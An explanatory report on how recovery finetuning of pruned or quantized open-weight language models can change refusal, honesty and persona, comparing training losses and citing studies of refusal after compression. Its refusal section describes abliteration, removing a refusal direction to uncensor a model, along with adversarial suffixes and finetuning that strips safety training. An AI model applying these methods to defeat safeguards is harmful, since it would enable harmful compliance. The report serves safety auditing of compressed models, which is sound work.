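# Recovery finetuning of compressed language models and its unaudited effects on refusal, honesty and persona

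## What is recovery finetuning, and why might it matter for a model's safety?

Recovery finetuning, or healing, is a short training run done after a language model has been compressed, to restore abilities that the compression damaged. A language model is mostly a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. Compression shrinks that collection so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, but it usually makes the model worse. Further training on a modest amount of text repairs much of the loss, at least on the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that the people compressing the model check.

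Compression and recovery finetuning raise a safety question because other people do them after the developer's safety tests. A developer such as Meta or OpenAI trains a model on a huge body of text, then aligns it by training it further to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and keep to an intended character. The developer tests the result and, if the model is open-weight, publishes the weights for anyone to download. Somebody else, often with no connection to the developer, then compresses the weights, trains them again and republishes them under a new name.

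Many model downloads come from such intermediaries. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the download history of Hugging Face, the main public repository for open-weight models. Among models less than a year old, three groups that mostly convert other people's models into more efficient formats accounted for over 22% of downloads. The share of downloads going to quantized models (a form of compression explained below) rose from 3.8% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025, and 7% of downloads went to models that had been through at least two rounds of modification. These figures include image and speech models and do not separate retrained models from merely converted ones, so they indicate how much is downloaded through intermediaries but not how common healing is.

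A person who looks for "the 4-bit version" of a well-known model is also often choosing among several. *EvoCache* (2026) reports an audit of the 1,000 most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on ordinary computers. Of the 100 most popular language models, 61 came from at least two independent publishers. Where different publishers offered the same model at the same compression setting, they had no identical file in common in 98% of cases. Files with different bytes can still produce nearly the same behaviour, and many of these probably do.

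### Quantization and pruning

A weight is a number by which a model multiplies a signal passing through it. In the smallest example in *Quantization from the ground up* (Rose, 2026), an input of 2.0 is multiplied by a weight of 0.5 to give 1.0. A language model has billions of weights, and developers commonly publish each one in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so eight billion weights take up 16 gigabytes.

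Quantization stores the same weights in fewer bits. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, the 8 billion weights take 4 gigabytes. A simple version divides the weights into small blocks and picks a scale s for each block. It stores each weight w as only the whole number q = round(w/s), and the model runs with s × q in place of w. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.237 is stored as 2 and used as 0.2. Four bits can represent only 16 different numbers, so every weight in a block must be rounded to one of 16 values.

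The 4-gigabyte figure is a lower bound. One 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, which brings the total to 4.5 gigabytes. Compression tools also tend to leave the model's input and output layers in their original precision, according to Red Hat's *LLM quantization guide* (2026). The guide reports an accuracy loss of about 1% for 4-bit versions of models with 70 billion or more weights, and 2 to 5% for models with 7 to 14 billion. Red Hat, a software company, publishes such models and maintains a tool for making them, so it has an interest in these figures. They cover only benchmark accuracy.

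Pruning removes parts of the model. It can set individual weights to zero, which saves memory only if the file format and hardware can skip the zeros. It can also delete whole layers, the stages that process text one after another. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many parallel subnetworks ("experts"), and a router sends each fragment of text to a few of them. Pruning can delete some of these experts.

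Deleting layers can severely damage a model, and some abilities suffer much more than others. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed two of the sixteen layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The pruned model kept 43% of its original score on following instructions and 0% on function calling, which means invoking outside software in the right format. The researchers then finetuned it on about a million tokens (word fragments), or a few hundred weight updates. Function calling recovered to 88% of its original score and instruction following to 67%, but mathematics reached only 38%. The training data resembled the tests, so recovery on other tasks may be weaker. Still, these gains explain why people who prune models usually finetune them afterward.

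### Three kinds of compressed release

Compressed models circulate under names that look much alike, and only some of them have gone through recovery finetuning.

In plain quantization, a program rounds each weight to the nearest available level and saves the file. This uses no training or data, and the only changes to the model are rounding errors.

Quantization methods such as GPTQ and AWQ run a small sample of text, called a calibration set, through the model to find which weights matter most for its output, then reduce the rounding error in those weights. GPTQ also adjusts weights it has not yet rounded to offset earlier rounding errors. These methods are designed to keep each layer's output close to the original, and they don't train the model to imitate the sample. A typical example is the model card (the description that accompanies a published model) of *Llama 3.1 70B Instruct FP8*,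 which lists a collection of news articles as the calibration data and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, as the evaluation. Quantization with no gradient training afterward is usually called post-training quantization, or PTQ, whether or not it uses a calibration set.

Recovery finetuning is gradient training done after a model has been compressed. The computer compares the model's output with a target, works out which small change to each trainable weight would reduce the mismatch, makes those changes and repeats, typically hundreds of times or more. The target may be the next word of a text or the output of the original model. Either way, the weights move towards whatever the training data, called the healing corpus, rewards. That corpus can be broad or narrow. *Gradually Compacting Large Language Models for Reasoning Like a Boiling Frog* (2026), which calls the step "recovery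 tuning", uses mathematics problems with worked solutions and adds reinforcement learning on harder problems.

A single release can go through several stages of compression and training, as Multiverse Computing's Hypernova-60B did. In *Quantization-Aware Healing*, Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) describe how they cut OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B to about half its size, trained it to recover, converted it to 4 bits and trained it again for 400 steps. The published weights then received further training that the paper does not cover. OpenAI had already released the original with most of its weights in 4 bits, so a low bit count alone does not show that an outsider has altered a model.

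The labels on Hugging Face also don't reliably show whether a compressed model was retrained. Its documentation page *Model Cards* lists four relations between a model and the one it derives from: adapter, merge, quantized and finetune. There is no label for pruning or recovery finetuning. A model that was pruned, retrained and then quantized can carry the same "quantized" label as one that was only quantized.

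Rounding and recovery finetuning can both change a model's behaviour, so a release that was only rounded is not necessarily safe, and a finetuned one is not necessarily dangerous. Rounding approximates the original weights, whereas finetuning optimises the model for a separate objective, which may or may not include the behaviour that the developer tested. Evidence about the effects of rounding is therefore weak evidence about the effects of finetuning, and vice versa.

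### Refusal, honesty and persona as measurements

Refusal is the easiest of the three to count. The unsafe-prompt refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it declines. XSTest, a common test set, contains both kinds of request, including harmless questions that sound dangerous. Dhoka and colleagues used 100 prompts of each kind and counted an answer as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained one of 27 stock phrases. This crude rule matched a human reader's judgment on 92% of a sample of 240 answers, but it does not measure whether compliant answers were actually harmful. Studies that report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that draw a compliant answer, often try to judge harm as well, so their results depend on the judge used.

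Studies should report refusal rates on unsafe and harmless prompts side by side, because a combined score can hide large differences in behavior. If a study averages the refusal rate on unsafe prompts with the compliance rate on harmless ones, a model that refuses 97% of unsafe and 51% of harmless prompts scores 73, and a model that refuses 50% and 6% scores 72. Dhoka and colleagues observed both profiles in one model, the first before pruning and the second after one of their healing runs.

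Honesty has at least three measurable parts. Truthfulness is the tendency to give true answers, particularly when a false answer is popular. Admitting ignorance means declining to answer when the model has no basis for an answer. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time when it assigns its answers a probability of 90% is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. *UniComp* (2026), which compares compression methods, includes 352 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 100 from a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text.

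Pruning a model destroys knowledge, sometimes without much effect on perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark on which some pruned models lost over 97% of their accuracy on factual questions while their perplexity stayed reasonable. Such a model will give many false answers because it no longer has the facts. Whether it has also become less honest depends on whether it says that it does not know or invents an answer. A truthfulness score alone does not separate lost knowledge from reduced honesty.

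Persona means a model's stable manner and self-description. Some of it is easy to measure, such as the average length of answers or how often the model correctly states its name and maker. Sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user, takes more work to measure. Researchers usually state an opinion in the prompt and check whether the model's answer shifts to match it. *UniComp* also has sets of prompts for this. Tone is harder still to measure and generally needs a human or another model as judge.

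### What "unaudited" means

In this report, a recovery-finetuned model is unaudited if nobody has published tests of its refusal, honesty and persona on the weights that people download. Its maker may have run such tests privately, but users have no way to know.

The original developer's tests don't cover the recovered model, because they were run on different weights. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose a standard safety card. Its closing notice limits the contents to "this specific release and checkpoint" and calls for a new evaluation after any finetuning. Toh and Jain (2026) agree in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, and cite experiments in which a few hundred training examples removed a model's safety training. Those experiments were deliberate attacks, so they show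 that a little training can undo alignment, but not how often well-meant training does.

Tests run after healing mostly measure capability. Ryskulov and colleagues report nine benchmarks, covering knowledge, science, mathematics, coding, instruction following, tool use and long documents. They report no test of refusal, although their training mixture included safety data. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), a study of layer pruning, evaluates healing on eight question-answering and reasoning tasks. Unusually, *FN-Prune* (2026), which prunes experts without retraining, states that it does not assess safety and warns against treating its compression results as evidence of safety. Dhoka and colleagues are an exception because they track refusal through both pruning and healing. These are examples and not a survey of the field, but a focus on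 capability follows from the purpose of healing, which is to restore scores. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* likewise advises publishers of quantized versions to document "performance differences", without elaborating.

Counts of model cards suggest the same. Chae and colleagues found safety-related content in 75% of the 500 most-downloaded models' cards, but their keyword list includes ordinary words such as "capabilities" and "availability", so the true share is probably lower. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, examined 2,688 finetuned versions of four small models. Keyword filters left 1,298 descriptions, and a language model judge found that 147 of them documented any safety-related intent or measure, which is 11% of the filtered descriptions and about 5% of all the models. Even these figures may be too high, since the researchers' own notes on the models they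 studied count an announced removal of refusals as a safety note. These models are ordinary finetunes, and healed models could be documented better or worse.

An unaudited change need not be harmful. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) describes a pruning method designed for safety that raised a model's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 55.7% to 93.2% without any finetuning. Healing can shift refusal in either direction, depending on the model and the training mixture. Ordinary finetuning can also improve safety by accident. Han and Takahashi ran the same tests on several derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. One, which its makers had finetuned on general instructions, with no safety note on its model card, scored 6 points better than the original on resisting harmful requests. Another, which its makers had documented as trained on a content-safety dataset, scored 14 points worse, although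 a reader of the two model cards would probably have expected the opposite.

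## How is a compressed model retrained, and what ties it to the original?

Recovery recipes differ mainly in where the training target comes from. In the older and simpler recipes, it comes from a dataset somebody else wrote, and the original model plays no part after compression. In several newer ones, the original model supplies the target, either by writing the answers or by providing its next-token probabilities. This matters for alignment because outsiders usually don't have the developer's safety data, so the original model is their best available record of how the developer trained it to behave.

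### Training on web text or instructions

An early use of the word "healing" for this retraining appears in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024). The researchers removed a run of consecutive layers from models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters, picking the run whose output most resembled its input, since removing it should disturb the later layers least. The layer after the gap still receives signals unlike those it learned to process, so they trained each pruned model for 5,000 steps on C4, a large collection of web pages, to repair the mismatch.

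The training target was simply the next token of each page, and the loss was cross-entropy. If the model gives probability q(y) to the token y that actually comes next, the loss at that position is

CE = −log q(y)

and training lowers the average over the corpus. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.05 costs 3.0. The original model does not appear in the formula. That was a reasonable choice here, because these models had gone through pretraining only, and web text resembled what they had learned from. For an aligned model, the same corpus resembles an earlier stage of training than the one that taught it to refuse.

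Gromov and colleagues also froze most of the weights. They used a version of LoRA, which keeps each large weight matrix W fixed and adds to it the product AB of two thin matrices, training only A and B. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a pair of thin matrices of rank 8 has about 65,000. After training, one can add AB into W permanently and discard A and B. The finished model then has the same shape as the pruned one, with no separate part that reveals the retraining.

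In *LLM-Pruner*, Ma, Fang and Wang (2023) retrained on instructions instead of web text. They made two passes through about 50,000 examples from a cleaned copy of Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, which took three hours on a single GPU. LLaMA-7B with a fifth of its parameters removed averaged 56.8% on seven multiple-choice tests before this training and 60.1% after it, compared with 63.3% for the intact model. A similar recipe was still in use in July 2026, when Kara laouar, Bouyahiaoui and Boutorh (2026), in *TriSP*, made two passes through 25,000 Alpaca examples to retrain models pruned by a new method. For Vicuna-7B, a chat model, cut to half its size, the training lowered perplexity from 31.7 to 14.8, compared with 6.8 for the intact model.

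Instructions work well as healing data because they retrain an ability that pruning damages early. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, pruned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct step by step and found that instruction following failed first. By the time they had removed 30% of the prunable structure, the model's score on a test of explicit instructions had fallen from 0.74 to 0.41, whereas knowledge and reasoning kept over half of their original accuracy even at 50%. They argue that many wrong answers occur because the model no longer responds in the expected form, not because it has lost the facts. In their recovery runs, training on general instructions raised average scores by 0.010, compared with 0.005 for training on mathematics problems, so the advantage was small. Refusal is also a learned way of responding and could be fragile for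 the same reason, but they did not test it.

OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model from 2022, generated the answers in the Alpaca dataset, starting from 175 tasks written by people. Retraining a compressed Meta or Alibaba model on Alpaca therefore trains it to answer as an older OpenAI model did, including in tone, length and which requests it refuses.

### Choosing the data by damage

*PASER* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the original model to choose which examples to train on. It first groups the instructions by meaning, in the hope that each group corresponds to one ability. It then runs the original and the pruned model over each example's answer and measures how far their next-token probabilities diverge. Each group's share of the training examples is proportional to its average divergence, so if two groups averaged 0.3 and 0.1, a set of 1,000 examples would include 750 from the first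 and 250 from the second. Within a group, the method favors examples with a large divergence relative to the computation they require, and it skips those whose content conflicts with examples already chosen.

On LLaMA2-7B with a quarter of its parameters pruned, this raised the average on seven reasoning tests from 57.8 to 61.1, close to the intact model's 62.9. Training on all of Alpaca cut the average to 35.6 and raised perplexity from 20 to 736. He and colleagues attribute the damage to irrelevant and conflicting examples in the full dataset, which may be part of the cause. But Ma and colleagues had obtained gains from almost the same data with the same pruning method, at a slightly lower pruning ratio, so a perplexity of 736 looks more like the result of a failed training run. Either way, healing does not reliably help, even on the measures it is meant to improve.

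The method only partly ties the pruned model's alignment to the original. It uses the original model to find where the damage is, but the training target is still the dataset's answer. An example on which the pruned model has stopped refusing would rank high for selection, and if the dataset's answer complies, training on it would move the model further from the original's behavior. The method also cannot detect damage on kinds of prompts that are missing from the instruction pool.

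### Copying the original's answers or probabilities

A simple way to tie a pruned model to the original is to finetune it on the original's answers to a dataset's prompts, in place of the dataset's own answers. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. They removed a quarter of the layers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and finetuned it on the unpruned model's answers to prompts from the Alpaca dataset. The pruned model kept 91.4% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, 25.9 percentage points more than after finetuning on Alpaca's own answers. Both runs used the same prompts and pruning, so the gain came from the answers.

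Training a pruned model on the original's outputs does not always fully restore an ability. When the researchers trained all the pruned Llama model's weights on the original's solutions to school mathematics problems, it reached only 51.5% on new problems of the same kind, against 79.3% for the unpruned model. The remaining layers apparently could not carry out some of the computation. Refusing outright is probably easier to relearn than arithmetic, but distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them may not be.

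Distillation goes further and copies the original's probabilities. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, as the 2015 paper is called, set out the idea for neural networks in general: a student model learns to match the whole output distribution of a teacher. For language models the usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write p(v) for the teacher's probability of token v and q(v) for the student's. At each position,

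KL = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is zero when the two distributions agree exactly and positive otherwise.

A borderline harmless prompt shows how the two losses differ. Suppose a user asks how to kill a process on a Linux server and, for simplicity, that the first token of the answer determines whether the model refuses. The original and compressed models both assign a probability of 0.20 to refusing and 0.80 to answering, and the answer in the healing corpus complies with the request.

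Training acts on the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. For cross-entropy, the gradient on a token's logit is the student's probability minus the label, as *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation* (2020) sets out, and the label is 1 for the token in the corpus and 0 for every other token. For the KL loss it is the student's probability minus the teacher's, according to the derivation in *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025). On the refusal logit this gives

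cross-entropy: 0.20 − 0 = 0.20

KL: 0.20 − 0.20 = 0

Training moves a logit opposite to its gradient, so cross-entropy lowers the chance of refusal even though the compressed model already behaved exactly like the original. The KL loss leaves that chance unchanged. If steps of size 1 were applied directly to the logits, the first cross-entropy step would lower the chance of refusal from 0.20 to 0.14, and the second would lower it to 0.11. Real steps are far smaller and act through weights that many prompts share, but cross-entropy keeps pushing refusal down as long as any chance of it remains.

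The contrast is sharper if compression has already changed the model. The table shows the gradient on the refusal logit for three states of the compressed model, with the teacher still at 0.20. A positive number means training makes refusal less likely.

| Compressed model's chance of refusing | Cross-entropy, compliant label | KL, teacher at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
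| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

If compression has halved the chance of refusing, the KL loss restores it, while cross-entropy lowers it further. Lower refusal on this prompt would be an improvement because the request is harmless, but the same weights may also control refusal of harmful requests. If the corpus had contained a refusal here, the cross-entropy gradient would instead have been 0.20 − 1 = −0.80, a strong push towards refusing a harmless question.

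Training on the original model's own answers falls between the two losses, and how closely it approximates distillation depends on how the model produces those answers. If the model samples from its own probabilities, it will refuse this prompt 20% of the time, and the cross-entropy gradients will average out to zero, as they do under the KL loss. If it always gives its most likely answer, every training answer to this prompt will comply, and training will reduce refusal as Alpaca would. With one sampled answer per prompt, the gradient matches distillation on average but is noisy.

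Neither loss directly measures how the model responds to harmful prompts that are missing from the healing corpus, because both are averages over that corpus. If the corpus contains no request for help with a poisoning, for example, the model can start to comply with such requests without any term in the loss changing. Training can still affect that behaviour through the shared weights, for better or worse.

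### Retraining in low precision

Quantization makes retraining harder because rounding blocks the gradient: a tiny change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same. Quantization-aware training (QAT) solves this by keeping a precise copy of each weight while running the model with the rounded one. It calculates the gradient as if rounding had not happened and uses it to update the precise copy. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.237 was rounded to 0.2. If training moves the precise copy to 0.251, it rounds to 0.3 instead. Only the rounded values go into the published file.

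Quantization-aware training (QAT) normally uses cross-entropy on labels. Quantization-aware distillation (QAD) keeps the simulated rounding but replaces that loss with the KL divergence from the full-precision model. In *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, NVIDIA's Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026) compared the two on the 49-billion-parameter Llama Nemotron Super after training on about 0.3 billion tokens, measuring both losses on 5,000 held-out examples.

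| Version | KL divergence from the original | Cross-entropy on labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 0 | 0.408 |
| 4 bits, QAT | 0.311 | 0.408 |
| 4 bits, QAD | 0.004 | 0.416 |

The QAT model had drifted far from the original's output distribution and the QAD model hardly at all, although judged by the labels alone, QAT had restored the model perfectly and QAD had fallen slightly short. Xin and colleagues write that QAT was "effectively acting as an additional post-training stage". In the two-way choice from the example above, QAT's divergence of 0.311 would mean that the chance of refusing had fallen from 20% to about 2%, while QAD's 0.004 would mean a fall to between 16 and 17%. These percentages are only an illustration, since the measured divergences are averages over many ordinary tokens and the researchers did not measure refusal.

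The drift hurt performance where the original model owed its skills to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying answers and receiving rewards. AceReason Nemotron, a small mathematics and coding model, scored 63.5% on a competition mathematics test in 16 bits and 58.7% after plain rounding. QAT lowered the score to 46.1%, while QAD raised it to 62.0%. The labels used for QAT came from a stage before the reinforcement learning, so QAT partly undid the later stage. Developers often use reinforcement learning for alignment too, and training on ordinary labels could plausibly undo some of that as well. However, for a vision-language model with a simpler training history, QAT did about as well as QAD.

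Xin and colleagues also report the best evidence that distillation can preserve behaviour outside the healing corpus. When they trained AceReason on code alone, its mathematics score recovered to 62.0%, the same as when they trained it on both mathematics and code. QAD on random strings of tokens did not break the model, which performed about as well as it had after plain rounding. A teacher's probabilities carry information about more than the topic of the text, so refusal might survive distillation on a corpus with no harmful prompts. But mathematics and code are closely related, and the damage from rounding was mild, whereas pruned models have much more to relearn.

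Quantization-Aware Healing (QAH), the method behind Multiverse Computing's Hypernova-60B, handles that harder case, in which training follows both the cutting and the rounding. Ryskulov and colleagues use the original, uncut model as the teacher in both stages. Standard QAD would instead use the half-size model from before the final rounding, which is itself the product of an earlier healing run. The original model can teach the compressed one despite their different architectures because the loss compares only their output probabilities.

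They compared QAH with QAT on a version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B cut to 9 billion parameters, using the average of three benchmarks. QAH peaked at 54.9 after about 100 steps and QAT at 54.6 after about 700. QAH then stayed within about two points of its peak through step 1,200, while QAT lost nearly 19 points. The researchers' explanation is similar to the gradient example: training against a teacher stops changing the student once the two match, whereas cross-entropy keeps adjusting the model to fit the labels and degrades its other abilities. Each curve is a single run on one model, so the exact numbers are weak evidence, but Xin and colleagues also saw QAT damage models that QAD repaired.

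It is less certain whether the original is a better teacher than the half-size model, because Ryskulov and colleagues did not compare the two. They acknowledge this and call the comparison the most valuable experiment to add. The alignment argument for using the original does not depend on benchmark scores. If the first round of healing has shifted refusal, a student taught by the resulting model will learn to reproduce that shift.

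A retrained model can also match the original's outputs while differing from it internally. Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Matching*, compared the internal signals of quantized models with those of the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical geometry. The last layer of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano scored 0.983 after plain rounding but only 0.740 after QAD, even though two of its three benchmark scores had risen and the third was unchanged. Adding a penalty for internal differences raised the similarity to 0.985 with little training overhead. A model that produces the same outputs through different internal computations may behave differently from the original on inputs unlike the healing corpus. Harmful requests are often such inputs, but the study did not test them.

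### Equal perplexity and unequal behaviour

One study seems to show that the teacher is unnecessary. In *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models*, Nema, Kadiyala and Krishnamurthy (2026) tested 72 combinations of quantization, pruning and recovery on four models with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters. They retrained the compressed models with LoRA for 200 steps on 256 excerpts from C4, each at most 128 tokens. In a side experiment on pruned models, they ran this training once with the original model as teacher and once with cross-entropy alone. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better.

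| Model and share of weights pruned | Pruned only | Healed with teacher | Healed without teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, 50% | 59.7 | 34.7 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, 50% | 146.2 | 46.5 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 50% | 1,090.0 | 28.8 | 27.5 |
| Nemotron-Mini-4B, 30% | 58.0 | 23.2 | 25.0 |

Each method did better in two comparisons. Nema and colleagues conclude that the LoRA training itself repairs the model and that practitioners can leave out the teacher, which halves the memory needed for this step. This conclusion looks sound for perplexity. It also gives a third party with one GPU a good reason to choose the method with no tie to the original model.

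The two kinds of healed model may still behave differently when their perplexities are similar. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy, so it depends only on the probability a model gives to the token that came next. Two models can give that token the same probability and distribute the rest quite differently. In the NVIDIA comparison, for example, the cross-entropies of 0.408 and 0.416 correspond to perplexities of 1.50 and 1.52, and the version with the slightly worse perplexity had stayed close to the original.

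The average also hides rare events. Whether a model refuses can depend on the first few tokens of its answer to a particular kind of request, and Wikipedia articles contain no such requests. A model could stop refusing entirely and still score the same on that text.

Perplexity can be a misleading measure of ordinary ability after healing as well as after pruning. In the layer-pruning experiments of Gromov and colleagues, healed models still predicted web text fairly well after losing so many layers that their accuracy on exam questions fell to chance. When Kara laouar and colleagues healed Mistral-7B at 20% pruning, perplexity worsened slightly, from 6.15 to 6.35, while average accuracy improved from 59.5% to 62.6%.

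Nema and colleagues checked perplexity against four accuracy benchmarks, and every configuration with a perplexity below 22 kept more than 97% of its original average. But all eight healed models in the table have a perplexity above 22, and the benchmarks cover neither refusal nor tone. The training was also very short, so the difference between the two losses may appear only later, when the gross damage has been repaired and training on the labels continues to change the model. In Multiverse's experiment, the two benchmark peaks were nearly equal and the collapse came afterwards.

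### Choices that can matter for alignment

The settings vary enormously between recipes that all go by the name of healing or recovery.

| Study | Target | Amount of training | Peak learning rate | Weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gromov and colleagues | Next token of web text | 164 or 328 million tokens | 0.000003 to 0.0003 | LoRA on the parts that process each token separately |
| Kara laouar and colleagues | Alpaca's answers | 25,000 examples, twice | 0.0001 | LoRA on attention, the parts that combine tokens |
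| Nema and colleagues | Web text, with or without a teacher | 200 steps on 256 excerpts | 0.0002 | LoRA on two attention matrices per layer |
| Xin and colleagues (QAD) | Full-precision model's probabilities | 0.3 to 6 billion tokens | 0.000001 to 0.00001 | The quantized model's own weights |
| Ryskulov and colleagues (QAH, 60B model) | Uncut model's probabilities | 400 steps, at most about 0.8 billion tokens | 0.000005 | All but the embeddings, normalisation layers and parts of attention |

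The training objective determines whether the original model has any influence on the result. Besides labels and distillation, retraining can use reinforcement learning. *QATFactory* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an open tool that supports both distillation and reinforcement learning on a model with simulated rounding. In the paper's experiments, reinforcement learning with simulated rounding improved average mathematics scores by 2.7 points over doing the reinforcement learning first and rounding afterwards. A reward for correct mathematics is no more related to refusal than a label from Alpaca is.

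The choice of teacher matters in distillation because the student learns the teacher's behaviour. Salim and colleagues healed pruned Llama models with Google's Gemma 3 12B as the teacher. This is a reasonable way to recover ability, but the student also learns Gemma's habits, including any differences in what Gemma refuses and how it describes itself. A larger teacher is not always better, even for benchmark scores. When Xin and colleagues distilled a quantized 9-billion-parameter model from a 12-billion-parameter model in the same family, it scored 69.8% on competition mathematics, compared with 71.5% when its own full-precision version was the teacher. To preserve tested behaviour, the natural teacher is the exact model the developer tested, run with the same system prompt and chat format.

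The corpus determines which prompts the loss covers. Multiverse's mixture includes safety data, so some of its distillation probably took place on prompts that the original refuses. The other recipes in the table make no special provision for this. The effect on refusals also depends on small technical settings. To save space, Multiverse stored only the teacher's 100 most likely tokens at each position. A refusal with a probability of 0.20 would be on that list. A token outside the list has either no target or a target of zero, depending on how the software handles the missing probability. According to the derivation in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, a target of zero lowers the student's probability for that token, so very unlikely refusals could become slightly less likely.

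The number of training tokens and the learning rate together limit how far the weights can move. The effect of more training depends on the loss. Under a KL loss, it should bring the student closer to the teacher, at least on the corpus, while under cross-entropy it fits the student more closely to the labels. Too high a learning rate can do harm even with a good teacher. In NVIDIA's tests on Nemotron Nano 9B V2, raising it from 0.000001 to 0.0001 lowered the competition mathematics score from 71.5% to 65.2%. Publishers also have to decide when to stop training. Xin and colleagues took the ten checkpoints with the lowest validation loss and kept the one with the best benchmark average. Such a rule would not detect a difference in refusal between two checkpoints that perform equally well in mathematics.

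The choice of which weights to train affects how much memory retraining needs and how closely the result matches the original. Xu and colleagues found that distilling Qwen3.5-9B through LoRA used 2.9 times less GPU memory than training all the weights, but recovered less accuracy, and larger LoRA matrices did not close the gap. Freezing sensitive parts can prevent damage. When Ryskulov and colleagues trained the embeddings and normalisation layers, the models became worse than the compressed model before retraining, especially at higher learning rates. Training only a few weights can still change behaviour a lot. Nema and colleagues made an unusable 7-billion-parameter model fairly fluent in about two minutes by training LoRA matrices that amounted to about 0.1% of its parameters.

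## Does healing restore refusal or change it again?

Isolating healing's effect on refusal requires measuring the same model as released, after compression, and after healing. Most studies omit one of these measurements or compress and train the model in a single step. Dhoka and colleagues took all three on four small models and found that the effects were mixed. Pruning made every model refuse fewer harmful requests, and healing usually restored much of that refusal. After healing, however, one model also went back to refusing half of all harmless requests, as the original had. When the healing data contained no safety examples, the same model still answered half of the harmful requests.

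### What compression does on its own

In many aligned models, refusal depends largely on a single direction in the internal signals. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. If one averages these lists over many harmful prompts and subtracts the average over harmless ones, the result is a candidate "refusal direction" r:

r = average signal on harmful prompts − average signal on harmless prompts

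Removing the component along the refusal direction r from the model's activations makes it answer harmful requests, and adding r makes it refuse harmless ones. People who want an uncensored model sometimes remove r from the weights permanently, a method called abliteration.

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for this direction in compressed versions of Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct. They calculated candidate directions from 128 prompts of each kind, at every layer and several token positions, and kept the one that best controlled refusal on another 32 of each. They did no retraining, so their results concern compression alone. They left out quantization-aware training because the finetuning it involves might itself affect safety.

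A single direction still controlled refusal in every compressed model. In all four quantized models, the researchers found it at the same layer and token position as in the original model, and its cosine similarity to the original direction was at least 0.99, where 1 means identical. In four of the five pruned models, they found it at a different layer or token position. Similarity in the pruned models ranged from 0.34 to 0.90.

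The table shows these similarities and the attack success rate on 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a common test set. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda also considers how strong a signal each weight receives on a calibration set. The researchers ran Wanda once with harmful requests that Llama 2 had refused and once with general instructions. An adversarial suffix is text that an attacker appends to a prompt to defeat refusal.

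| Model and pruning method | Similarity to original direction | Attack success, plain prompts | Attack success, adversarial suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original | 1 | 16% | 9% |
| Llama 2, Wanda with refusals | 0.35 | 17% | 13% |
| Llama 2, Wanda with general instructions | 0.54 | 17% | 24% |
| Llama 2, magnitude | 0.34 | 60% | 35% |
| Llama 3, original | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 3, Wanda with refusals | 0.73 | 1% | 4% |
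| Llama 3, Wanda with general instructions | 0.90 | 4% | 13% |

Chhabra and Khalili conclude that the shift in the refusal direction explains why pruned models lose more safety than quantized ones, but their numbers support this only weakly. Among the models pruned with Wanda, those whose direction moved further from the original resisted the suffix attack better, in both model families. Llama 3 pruned with general instructions kept its direction in the same place and still did worst of the Llama 3 models. Chhabra and Khalili also report no attack success rates for their quantized models and rely on earlier studies for the claim that quantization is safer. The table does show that the data used to choose which weights to prune can affect refusal even without further training.

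The 60% figure for magnitude pruning may overstate the number of harmful answers, because the researchers counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, even gibberish. The plain prompts also lacked Llama 2's chat format, which probably explains why even the intact model complied with 16% of them. With the format, it complied with 0.6%, even though the researchers were varying its sampling settings to provoke unsafe answers.

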